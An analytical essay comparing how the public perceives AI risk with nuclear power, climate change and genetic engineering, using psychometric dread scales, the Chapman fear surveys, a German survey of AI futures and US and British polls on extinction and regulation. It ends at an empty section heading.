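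Americans surveyed in 2018 gave failure to address climate change an average likelihood of 56% and an average impact of 2.25, according to the appendix published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They gave failure of regional or global governance 55% and 2.46. They rated the harmful consequences of AI near the bottom of the listed risks on both measures, close to those of synthetic biology, the listed risk most similar to genetic engineering. So they did not see AI as unusually catastrophic compared with other global risks. This is some evidence against the idea that people panic at the mere thought of AI, but it is eight years old and should be treated only as historical evidence.

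The percentages are hard to take literally. The survey defined a global risk as something that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. If all 15 risks averaged about 55%, as the two above do, people would be expecting about eight of them to occur within a decade, which would be extraordinary. More likely, many people who had no firm view picked an answer near the middle of the scale. If so, the answers are useful for comparing one risk with another, but not as estimates of probability, which the dispute about AI depends on.

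*U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, a survey by the American research organisation RAND, covers a shorter and more extreme list of hazards: harms from AI, asteroids and comets hitting Earth, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND (2024) also summarised what is known about the risks from the same six, at the request of the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Readers can therefore compare public perception with a specialist assessment of the same hazards. Most claims that the public worries too much or too little about AI are not based on such an assessment.

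The six hazards still aren't equivalent, because "nuclear war" and an asteroid impact are events, whereas "harms from artificial intelligence" covers everything from a biased hiring program to human extinction. A respondent can think some harm from AI is almost certain but a catastrophe is very unlikely, and a single rating can't show both. The list also leaves out nuclear power and synthetic biology, two of the three hazards that people most often compare with AI. The 2024 assessment includes synthetic biology only as a possible source of pandemics.

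When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change and about 17% AI or robots (Rethink Priorities, 2024). The polling company Savanta asked people in eight countries about global risks including climate change, weapons of mass destruction and AI. The most common concern was politically motivated violence, at 88%. When concern about the leading risk is that high, asking only whether people are concerned does little to show which risks worry them most intensely.

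### Fear as a substitute for dread

The best recent evidence on dread comes from a survey outside the psychometric tradition. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of a long list of things. The 2025 survey had 1,015 respondents, according to Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025* (2025). The figures below come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

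| Fear | Afraid or very afraid, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% |
| Russia using nuclear weapons | 53.7% |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 49.2% |
| Global warming and climate change | 48.8% |
| Nuclear accident or meltdown | 43.4% |
| Climate change affecting where I live | 41.5% |
| Technology that I don't understand | 25.9% |

AI and climate change are level, since the 0.4-point difference between them is far smaller than the margin of error, at least 3 points for a sample this size. AI's 5.8-point lead over nuclear accidents is probably large enough to be real, but only just. If we took fear as a direct measure of dread, AI would rank level with climate change and above nuclear power.

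The Chapman survey's fear question mixes how bad an outcome feels with how probable it seems, while the psychometric scales are meant to exclude probability. Corrupt officials top the Chapman list, though hardly anyone would call them a catastrophe in the way a meltdown is. People seem to report fear of things they believe are already happening, as well as of things that would be terrible if they did happen. Many people may fear AI taking jobs because they think it likely, and fear a meltdown less because they think it unlikely. Someone who believed a meltdown was near might well dread it more than unemployment.

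The Chapman question asks people about their own fear, whereas the Basel question, like the 1978 one, asks about people in general (whether "individuals" can reason about the risk calmly or have great dread for it). The Chapman question is better in this respect because it avoids at least part of Sjöberg's objection to the way researchers measure dread.

About a quarter of Americans are afraid of technology they don't understand (last row of the table), roughly half the share who fear AI replacing workers. A general fear of unfamiliar technology therefore can't explain most of the fear of AI, unless people who fear AI because it is new and strange don't recognise this in themselves.

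Chapman's spring 2026 survey included more AI items. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both above climate change, while AI replacing people at work ranked just below it. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* gives 51.9% for the political item and 49.7% for the economic one, from over 1,200 respondents with a margin of error of 3.79 points, and notes that the items ranked third to tenth are too close to order reliably. Whether AI ranks above climate change therefore depends on which harm the question names, and the differences are small.

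Chapman also asked in 2026 whether people felt more hopeful or more worried about various technologies, a rare case of AI and genetic engineering appearing in the same set of questions. Marketplace reports that people were more worried than hopeful about companies genetically engineering babies and about people forming romantic relationships with AI, but more hopeful than worried about medical advances and clean energy. "Genetic engineering" can refer to engineered babies or to GM food, and this ambiguity may also have affected the Norwich answers, so comparisons of AI with genetic engineering need to specify what both terms mean.

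### The comparison, scale by scale

The Basel researchers asked people to rate AI on all nine scales, but only in 2022, and gave them only the phrase, with no description. The table condenses their questions and lists earlier findings about the reference hazards, along with any later or separate evidence about AI from Chapman or from Zhang and Dafoe. "None" means neither of those surveys asked about that scale.

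| Scale | Basel question | Reference hazards | Other evidence on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dread | Can individuals reason about it calmly, or do they dread it? | Nuclear power was the most dreaded of 30 activities in 2013 | Fear level with climate change in 2025 |
| Catastrophe | Does it kill one person at a time or many at once? | Reactor accidents and DNA technology rated high on the dread factor in 1987 | Impact near the bottom of 15 global risks in 2018 |
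| Fatality | How fatal are the consequences? | Nuclear power was the most likely of the 30 to be fatal in 2013 | None |
| Control | Can the person exposed control it? | Nuclear power was the least controllable in 2013; Weber expected climate change to seem controllable | None |
| Voluntariness | Are people exposed voluntarily? | Egalitarians in Norwich rated nuclear power as less voluntary than others did | None |
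| Newness | Is it new or old? | Weber expected climate change to seem familiar | Indirect: fear of technology people don't understand |
| Known to those exposed | Do they know the risk? | DNA technology rated high on the unknown factor in 1987 | None |
| Known to science | Does science know the risk? | Nuclear power scored 2.47 in 2013, near "known precisely" | None |
| Delay | Is death immediate or delayed? | Part of the unknown factor in 1987 | None |

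The surveys come closest to a direct comparison on dread. For catastrophe, the nearest substitute is the 2018 impact ratings, which suggest that people then did not place AI alongside nuclear power. For climate change, the third column has only Weber's inferences, which look less reliable now that nearly half of Americans say they are afraid of climate change.

Control is the quality people most often have in mind when they compare AI with nuclear power, and the one for which the standard question is most misleading. In both the 1978 and the Basel versions, respondents rate whether the person exposed can control the risk. But AI researchers worry that the developers, or humanity as a whole, will be unable to control the system. Airline passengers can't control the plane, but they usually trust the pilots to do it. So a high rating for uncontrollability could come from someone who thinks the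 companies have AI under control but resents having no say. To find out whether people expect runaway AI, a survey would have to ask separately whether the people exposed can control the risk and whether anyone can control the system.

Voluntariness is hard to rate for AI for a different reason. People choose to use a chatbot, but they don't choose whether their employer buys one, whether a bank uses software to judge their loan application, or whether a company trains a more powerful model. I would guess the average rating is near the middle. As with accidents in the home in the Norwich survey, that average could come from two opposed groups of respondents, so it would not be evidence of indifference.

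The wording of the knowledge scales changed between 1978 and 2022 in a way that could lower AI's score. The 1978 question asked how precisely science knew the risks, while the Basel question asks whether the risk is known or unknown to science. Someone who has read that scientists argue about the dangers of AI could answer "known" to the Basel question because scientists are aware of the risk, but still believe that nobody can say how large it is. On the 1978 scale, the same person would have answered near the "not known" end. Nuclear power's 2013 score came from the older kind of question, so it isn't comparable with a Basel rating of AI.

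AI's newness has changed most since 2022. Researchers have used the term "artificial intelligence" since the 1950s, but most people first encountered a capable chatbot after the Basel survey had ended. Experience with chatbots may since have made the risk seem more familiar. Marketplace reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Familiarity may reduce worry, or people who worry about AI may avoid using it, and the Chapman data can't distinguish between these explanations.

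The surveys don't clearly support placing AI in the top right corner of the map, beside reactor accidents and DNA technology. I think advanced AI probably does belong there, because a hazard that could kill everyone and that specialists can't measure would rate high on dread and unknown risk almost by definition. But that conclusion comes from the meaning of the scales. In the surveys, people feared AI about as much as climate change, mostly feared economic and political harm, and gave AI a low rating for global impact in 2018.

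### Scales that ask about death

The psychometric questionnaire grew out of a debate about acceptable deaths, and three of the nine Basel questions are still about death: whether it is immediate or delayed, whether the risk kills one person or many at a time, and how fatal the risk's consequences are.

These questions suit a reactor, a car or a vaccine but are a poor fit for unemployment or election interference. A person who thinks AI will put ten million people out of work and kill nobody can't sensibly say whether death is immediate or delayed. On the catastrophe scale they could reasonably choose 1, because nobody dies, or 7, because the harm affects huge numbers of people at once.

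The effect on the map can be large. Suppose two people rate AI on the four scales from the earlier invented example. Both dread it equally, but one expects it to cause mass unemployment and the other expects it to kill millions.

| Scale | Expects mass unemployment | Expects millions of deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dread | 6 | 6 |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 7 |
| Unknown to the exposed | 6 | 6 |
| Delayed | 4 | 4 |
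| Position on the dread axis | −0.1 | 1.0 |

The positions come from the same steps as before, with ratings of 1, 4, 6 and 7 becoming standard scores of −1.18, 0, 0.78 and 1.18. The person who expects unemployment is therefore at

0.49 × 0.78 − 0.49 × 1.18 + 0.10 × 0.78 − 0.10 × 0 = −0.1

and the same sum with plus 1.18 in the middle gives 1.0 for the other. That puts one of them at an average hazard and the other level with the reactor, though they gave the same answer when asked about dread itself. If half the raters were of each kind, AI would land at about 0.5, which describes nobody.

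The distortion mostly understates fear. The dread factor includes catastrophe and fatality as well as dread, so people who fear harms other than death will score lower on it than their fear warrants. A moderate position for AI on the dread axis would therefore be weak evidence that people are calm about it. A high position would be more informative, because it would mean many raters thought of deaths without prompting.

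Surveys on genetic engineering had the same problem long before surveys on AI. Norwich residents rated it much higher for riskiness than for deaths, which Marris and colleagues could see only because they asked about each kind of harm separately. The same approach would work for AI, with questions about deaths, lost work, political harm and loss of human control. The results would be less comparable with the 1987 map, but I think that is worth it, because a comparison with nuclear power isn't very useful if it leaves out most of what people fear about AI.

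The Basel study avoids the problem for overall risk because it asks how risky or safe each item is. Its riskiness rating is therefore a better measure of general concern than the 1978 rating, which was about the chance of dying. Because the two ratings measure different things, nuclear power's perceived risk in the 2013 replication can't be compared with AI's in the Basel study.

*The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute study that the US National Science Foundation is funding from 2025 to 2028, should add evidence on how people judge catastrophic risks. The proposal lists AI with supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts, very lethal pandemics, nuclear war and bioweapons. The study is meant to measure how risky people think such dangers are, how much action they think is needed and which protective policies they prefer. It would also weigh the need for action against what it could displace,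 such as attention to basic needs or to less extreme hazards. Schubert and colleagues didn't measure what people would give up to prevent extinction. The proposal also raises the possibility that some people are indifferent to human extinction or even welcome it, which the nine standard scales can't record.

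## How AI's place changes with what people take AI to be

Raters who see only the words "artificial intelligence" don't all picture the same thing. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites a British survey in which only about half of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought mainly of robots. When researchers spell out what the AI does, the ratings spread across most of the scale.

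### A German survey of 71 AI futures

Brauner and colleagues, of RWTH Aachen University, surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender, education and employment. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from telling jokes to destroying humanity, and gave each person 15 at random. Participants rated whether each statement would come true, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. Each statement received about 230 ratings, so its average has a margin of error of roughly 7 points.

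The table condenses the wording of ten statements.

| In ten years | Expected | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| AI supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| AI determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
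| AI destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| AI drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| AI makes medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| AI keeps elderly people company | 34 | −6 | 26 | 18 |
| AI is humorous | −18 | −23 | −7 | 10 |

The first three rows had the highest risk ratings of all 71 statements. The three lowest ratings were for AI's humour, its company for elderly people, and its creation of valuable works of art (−11). The average risk rating was 35, and only 16 statements had a positive overall value.

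The destruction of humanity ranked 28th for risk, below AI writing the news (50). The researchers wanted people to judge how risky each future would be if it happened, and by that measure nothing could be worse than the end of humanity. Some raters probably scored it lower because they doubted it would happen, and others may not have taken it seriously. So its low ranking doesn't show that people think extinction would matter less than surveillance.

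On average, people leaned towards expecting that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, and they rated this 15 points riskier than the destruction of humanity, a gap too large to be due to chance. When Brauner and colleagues asked for the most important focus of AI governance, 45% chose human control and supervision, and 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer. Unlike the standard control scale, the German survey asked whether anyone at all can control AI.

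People sometimes see a risk for others that they don't see for themselves. AI destroying many jobs scored 49 for risk, but "threatens my professional future" scored 15, and most people did not expect it to happen. About a fifth of the sample had retired, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

### Everyday uses and advanced AI

Nine of the statements describe something like advanced AI: it escapes human control, destroys humanity, sees humans as a threat, has its own consciousness, recreates itself, optimises itself, knows everything, is more intelligent than humans, or surpasses them in its abilities. Their risk ratings average 46, against 35 for the whole list, and all fall between 38 and 57. Ratings for everyday uses vary far more, from −6 for keeping elderly people company to 58 for deciding who gets hired and 65 for administering justice. These Germans apparently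 worried more about a machine with power over people than about a very intelligent one. They saw some benefit in AI surpassing human abilities (10).

An older study found a similar pattern before ChatGPT existed. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, surveyed 891 Germans in autumn 2019. They assigned each person at random to consider AI in bank lending, job recruitment or medicine. The AI could do four things: recognise something (such as a disease), predict how it will develop, recommend an action, or decide on the action itself. Participants rated each from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening"), with these average results:

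| Field | Recognises | Predicts | Recommends | Decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Recruitment | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Medicine | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

In medicine, the threat rating rises by about 1.5 points when AI goes from recommending a treatment to choosing one. The rating depends heavily on the field when AI only detects or advises, and much less when it decides. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people dislike losing their autonomy, though they did not test this. The later German survey fits this suggestion, with a risk score of 21 for AI making medical diagnoses and 46 for AI deciding on treatments. The 2019 participants were not representative of Germany, as 82% had the highest school-leaving certificate, but comparisons between the three groups are still informative because participants were randomly assigned to them.

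Kieslich and colleagues also separated threat, the judgement that something could cause harm, from fear, the emotion that may follow. People who rated AI as more threatening reported more fear, but each of the four ratings had only a small effect. Someone can therefore think an AI system is threatening without feeling dread, and surveys that measure only threat or risk can't show how much dread people feel.

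### Benefit, risk and the affect heuristic

Brauner and colleagues also found that perceived risk and perceived benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in average value ratings across the 71 statements. The coefficient was .710 for benefit and −.504 for risk. People tended to rate a future about 7 points more positively than another if they thought it 10 points more useful, and about 5 points more negatively if they thought it 10 points riskier.

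For example, medical diagnosis scores 45.9 points higher than job destruction on benefit and 27.8 points lower on risk. The predicted gap in value is therefore

0.710 × 45.9 + 0.504 × 27.8 = 46.6

and the actual gap is 49.5. About 70% of the predicted gap comes from the benefit, so people seem to dislike the loss of jobs largely because they see nothing useful in it.

Expected likelihood had almost no relation to value (a correlation of .05), which is understandable because a person can consistently think that a future would be terrible and will never happen. Likelihood was also only weakly related to risk (.15, not statistically significant). This second result matters more for the dispute about AI, because measuring concern against expected harm requires risk ratings that rise with probability. The weak link may partly reflect the choice of statements, since people rated some pleasant futures,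 such as AI increasing social justice, among the least likely.

Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that people who see a technology as risky tend to see it as less useful. Psychologists explain this with the affect heuristic, in which people rely on an overall good or bad feeling instead of judging risk and benefit separately. Someone who likes a technology will therefore rate it both safer and more useful. The experiment Yudkowsky described, in which information about risk also changed people's views of the benefits, supports this explanation.

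If the heuristic is at work, people may start with a feeling and derive their ratings of risk and benefit from it, rather than weigh risk against benefit to arrive at a feeling, as the formula for value implies. The published correlations allow a rough test. If a single feeling were the only thing connecting the ratings of risk, benefit and value, and the value rating measured it perfectly, the correlation between risk and benefit would equal the product of their correlations with value. If the value rating measured the feeling imperfectly, the correlation between risk and benefit would have to be stronger than that product.

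| Correlation | Across the 71 statements | Across the 1,100 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk with value | −.80 | −.75 |
| Benefit with value | .90 | .87 |
| Risk with benefit, if one feeling explained everything | −.72 | −.65 |
| Risk with benefit, as observed | −.52 | −.64 |

Across statements, risk and benefit are less closely linked than they would be if a single feeling drove both. Raters evidently noticed that some futures, such as AI driving cars, are both risky and useful. Across people, the link is almost exactly as strong as a single feeling would make it. The article's table gives −.71 for the correlation between risk and value, which would make the predicted link −.62, still very close. So differences between AI futures partly reflect what people think would happen, while the difference between a worried person and a calm one looks more like a general liking or dislike of AI.

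This makes a person's risk rating weaker evidence of how dangerous they believe something is. Chapman University found in 2026 that heavy users of AI worry less about it. They may have learned that it is safer than they thought, or they may simply have come to like it. Likewise, people who dislike AI art may rate an AI catastrophe as riskier without having thought about how likely it is.

Brauner and colleagues go further and call the inverse relation a cognitive bias, which their data can't establish. Criminal misuse of AI really is both dangerous and useless to most people, so they can rate it that way without bias. A person who has concluded on good evidence that AI is dangerous would presumably dislike it too. The ratings of good outcomes are better evidence of bias. People gave AI creating many jobs a risk rating of 29 and AI acting according to moral concepts a rating of 34, which suggests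 that some of them were reacting to the word "AI" rather than to the outcome described.

### Germany and China compared

How people feel about AI may also vary between countries. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China about the same 71 statements. The participants, recruited through friends, relatives and colleagues, were mostly in their twenties and highly educated.

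| | Germany | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average risk | 18 | 4 |
| Average benefit | 7 | 22 |
| Average value | −12 | 20 |
| Weight of benefit in value | .715 | .484 |
| Weight of risk in value | −.337 | −.463 |
| Differences in value explained | 84% | 63% |

Chinese participants saw less risk and more benefit than German participants did, but their overall judgement depended more on risk. Even for a statement rated neutral on both risk and benefit, the model predicts a value of about 10 for the Chinese group and −10 for the German group, so risk and benefit don't account for the whole difference. Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in the government may explain some of the difference, but they did not measure that trust.

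Each group gave only 11 to 13 ratings per statement, so results for individual statements are unreliable, as the researchers warn. The small German sample rated the destruction of humanity −21 for risk, while respondents in the large German survey rated it 42. That gap is larger than the one between the small German sample and the Chinese group, which rated it 14. The averages over all statements are more reliable, but they describe young, educated acquaintances of researchers better than they describe either country's population.

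### Named risks and concrete scenarios

People who agree on what AI does may still react differently to a named danger than to a description of the product that carries it. To test this, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people between November 2024 and February 2025. Almost all were students at one American university, and most studied computer or data science. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also rated the risk of 10 AI applications, described without naming any danger, and how willing they would be to adopt each one.

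Average concern was 3.70 for the named risks and about 3.0 for the scenarios (the article gives both 2.98 and 3.10). Concern about privacy and data security was 3.98 as a named risk, but 3.14 in the scenario of a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. Concern about psychological impacts was 3.63 as a named risk, but 2.38 in the scenario of an assistant that manages someone's tasks and routines. The smallest drop, for bias, was not statistically significant.

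Yu and colleagues conclude that students fail to recognise in practice the risks they know in theory. Another explanation is that the students were rating different kinds of things. A "privacy risk" is only a harm, while a smart-home assistant also has uses, and the affect heuristic predicts that useful things will seem safer. Across the ten scenarios, average risk and average willingness to adopt correlate at −.96.

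The gap also varied with the students' field of study. The 23 participants from other fields averaged 3.15 for the named risks and 3.11 for the scenarios, so nearly all of the gap came from those studying computing or data. They may have learned in class which terms are supposed to be worrying. The comparison group is small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Of the twelve items, "general AI risks" scored lowest, at 2.99, and misuse scored highest, at 4.01. If general risks include misuse, concern about them should be at least as high. People who paid more for terrorism insurance on one flight than on a whole trip made a similar mistake. People asked only about "AI" may therefore report less concern than people asked about particular harms, even when their opinions are the same. The students did not rate human extinction, so the study can't show whether naming that danger raises or lowers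 concern about it.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

The best experiment on how the two kinds of concern interact addresses the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial that makes this assumption when it tells people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about its potential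 benefits.

In a study described in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants worried much more about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about extinction. Reading headlines that warned of catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

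This is evidence against a simple version of Weber's "finite pool of worry", at least for two dangers from the same technology. It doesn't settle Agar and Vilaça's complaint that fear of AI reduces concern about climate change. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from seeing years of coverage, and respondents can express concern about both dangers, whereas money and parliamentary time spent on one are not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but notes that institutions could still neglect current harms when they set agendas, fund research or write rules.

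The result partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. Those who think the public neglects advanced AI can point out that extinction worries people less than everyday harms, as their theory predicts. But the headlines did raise concern about catastrophe, so descriptions of a danger people have never experienced can still affect them. Those who think AI is feared too much can point out that talk of extinction increases fear, though the experiments can't show whether the increase left people's fear above or below a reasonable level.

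### Which AI hazards resemble a reactor and which a car

None of these studies used the full set of dread and unknown-risk scales, so sorting AI's hazards into types requires some judgement. Autonomous warfare, loss of human control and extinction belong near reactor accidents on the map, since they could kill many people who never agreed to the risk. The comparison with nuclear power works well only for these AI hazards.

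Driverless cars are closer to ordinary cars, because their accidents are immediate, visible and usually limited to a few people. Medical diagnosis by AI looks more like an X-ray, which people rarely dread. Diagnostic AI may seem riskier if it also chooses the treatment.

Criminal misuse and biased hiring are chronic hazards that harm people one at a time or in small groups, and people were familiar with fraud and discrimination long before AI. Surveillance of private life is harder to place. It would score high on unknown risk because the people watched may not notice it and its effects may take years to appear. It should score low on the fatal and catastrophic parts of dread because it rarely kills anyone directly.

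Yet the Germans gave criminal misuse and surveillance higher risk ratings than loss of control or extinction. Their greatest worries were mostly not the hazards that a psychometric map would place high on dread. Job loss also scored higher than extinction, but it fits the map badly because several of the map's scales concern death.

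## Whether fear of AI becomes a priority, and how it has moved since 2023

Risk ratings show how people judge a danger when a researcher brings it up, but not whether they think about it at other times or would deal with it before other problems. The two sides of the argument about AI make opposite predictions about whether people will treat it as a priority. Slovic found that people want the strictest regulation for the hazards they dread most, so if they dread advanced AI, they should demand action. The climate precedent suggests that a catastrophe nobody has experienced seems remote, so people should say AI worries them but give it a low priority. Polls since 2023 fit part of each prediction.

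### Concern with and without a prompt

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. An earlier question in the same poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people, so YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people. This one began with extinction in general, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI.

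Other answers in the second poll are a reason to read that figure cautiously. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes in the poll. Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI, even though the first includes the second. People made the same kind of mistake when pricing terrorism insurance. AI came fifth of the nine, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

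Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war was picked by 42% and AI by 4%, which put AI last of the five named causes, behind pandemics at 8%. Few respondents saw AI as the main threat to human survival. This is compatible with the 46% found by the earlier question about concern, because someone can fear AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction.

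A third kind of question is open-ended. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which British people picked up to three causes from a list.

| Who answered | What they had to do | AI | Most common answer |
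| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans, April 2023 | Say how concerned they were about each cause | 46% | Nuclear weapons and world war, 66% each |
| Americans, April 2023 | Pick the likeliest cause from a list | 4% | Nuclear war, 42% |
| British people, 2023 | Pick up to three causes from a list | 17% | Nuclear war, 55% |
| British people, 2024 | Write down three causes | 9% | Climate change, 58% |

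The drop from 17% to 9% understates the effect of removing the list. Elsey and Moss point out that most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked only two causes, while nearly everyone in their own survey named three. With about 50% more answers per person, each cause's share should rise by about half. Climate change rose by about that much, from 38% to 58%. AI should have reached about 25%, but its share was only about a third of that. Nuclear war fell as well, but many people wrote simply "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. They suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. The first explanation would mean that AI risk lacks salience, and the second that unprompted questions understate concern.

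The share of Americans who name AI unprompted as an extinction risk has risen. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, has asked Americans four times to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. AI appeared in 7% of answers in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each survey had about 300 respondents, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and the last two percentages have margins of error of four or five points. The rise from 7% is much too large for chance alone, but people who take online surveys for money may have noticed AI sooner than other Americans did. The survey's author calls the method rough and doesn't think the 24% means much by itself.

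Listing AI among the top three causes of human extinction also doesn't mean that someone thinks AI is likely to cause it. As a commenter on the results pointed out, a person who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still list three causes, and there are few other candidates besides nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The series is better evidence that the idea of AI causing extinction has spread than that people fear it.

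### Daily worry and support for action

Concern can also be low because people rarely think about the subject. Rethink Priorities asked its 2023 respondents how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72% worried only a little or not at all. Its researchers wanted to measure anxiety separately because "concerned" in YouGov's question could also refer to how probable or how bad the outcome seemed. Only 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

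Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 Americans in early 2025 and found that 44% worried at least a fair amount about AI, up from 28% two years earlier. A randomly chosen American from 2025 would be more worried than one from April 2023 about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The same comparison with mid-2024 gave 51%, so nearly all the growth came before then. The researchers thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to the technology, though they expected a major AI-related event to change it again.

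These results fit the prediction that people will treat an AI catastrophe as remote. But Americans already supported action on AI in 2023, when few of them worried about it day to day. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. More people supported than opposed a pause in some kinds of AI development, however pollsters worded the question. In its second poll, YouGov found 57% support when it asked the question alone, 61% when it described an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 60% when it also gave the critics' reply.

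Dread can't explain all of the demand for action, because far more people wanted regulation than worried much about AI. Many probably favoured rules for AI as they favour rules for medicines, which most people don't dread. Still, people who worried more, expected more harm, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more likely to support a pause. The links between worry or expected extinction and support for regulation were too weak to rely on.

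People can also support a rule in a survey without giving anything up. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 86% of Americans thought AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the companies seem likely to bear most of the burden of that slowdown. A poll for Politico the same month posed a harder choice. According to a Ukrainian account of the results, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), almost half of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Some of these people presumably want safety standards too. Asking people to choose between AI safety and lower taxes, or between AI safety and hospitals, would be a better measure of priority than either question.

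People also worry more about ordinary harms than about extinction. In 2023, daily worry was much more closely linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting it to wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities suggests that lost jobs are easier to imagine, and that people may feel they can do something about them. Even with jobs, people worry more about society than about themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Saad's Gallup report, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. That was up seven points from a year earlier, so the danger seems to be feeling less remote.

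The British study that Ng cited, in which the message about extinction largely failed, is consistent with this. But a message test measures how far a message changes people's minds, so a warning may fail because people already accept it. In the 2025 Rethink Priorities survey, people rated their agreement with several statements from −3 to 3. The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, close behind one about bias and privacy at 1.4, while one in favour of speeding AI up averaged −0.3. People who agreed with one statement about risk tended to agree with the others, which matches Hoes and Gilardi's finding that concern about catastrophe doesn't displace concern about present harms.

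### AI in Chapman's top ten

Two fears of AI entered the top ten of the Chapman survey for the first time in 2026, but both questions were new, so this doesn't prove that AI has become a priority. Popular Science mistakenly reports that 2026 was the first year with any questions about AI, but the 2025 list included AI replacing people in the workforce. KPQ's *AI Just Cracked America's Top 10 Fears (My Local Ones Differ)* (2026) prints the new top ten with percentages, so we can compare the two years.

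| Afraid or very afraid | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| Loved ones becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| AI harming the political process | not asked | 51.9% |
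| AI hurting the economy | not asked | 49.7% |
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 49.2% | 47.3% or less |

The last figure for 2026 follows from the ranking. Marketplace puts that fear in the top 25, just below climate change but outside the top ten, so it can have scored no higher than the terrorist attack in tenth place. The one fear of AI that Chapman measured in both years therefore did not grow and may have shrunk a little, though a two-point change is within the margin of error.

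Most of the other fears fell by more. If they had kept their 2025 scores, AI and politics would have ranked thirteenth at 51.9%, and AI and the economy eighteenth at 49.7%. AI reached the top ten partly because Chapman asked about it in new ways and partly because Americans reported less fear of corruption, illness and economic collapse. The ranking still matters, because priority is about rank, and about half the country is afraid of each of these AI harms. But the results are poor evidence that fear of AI surged between 2025 and 2026.

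### The September 2026 polls on human survival

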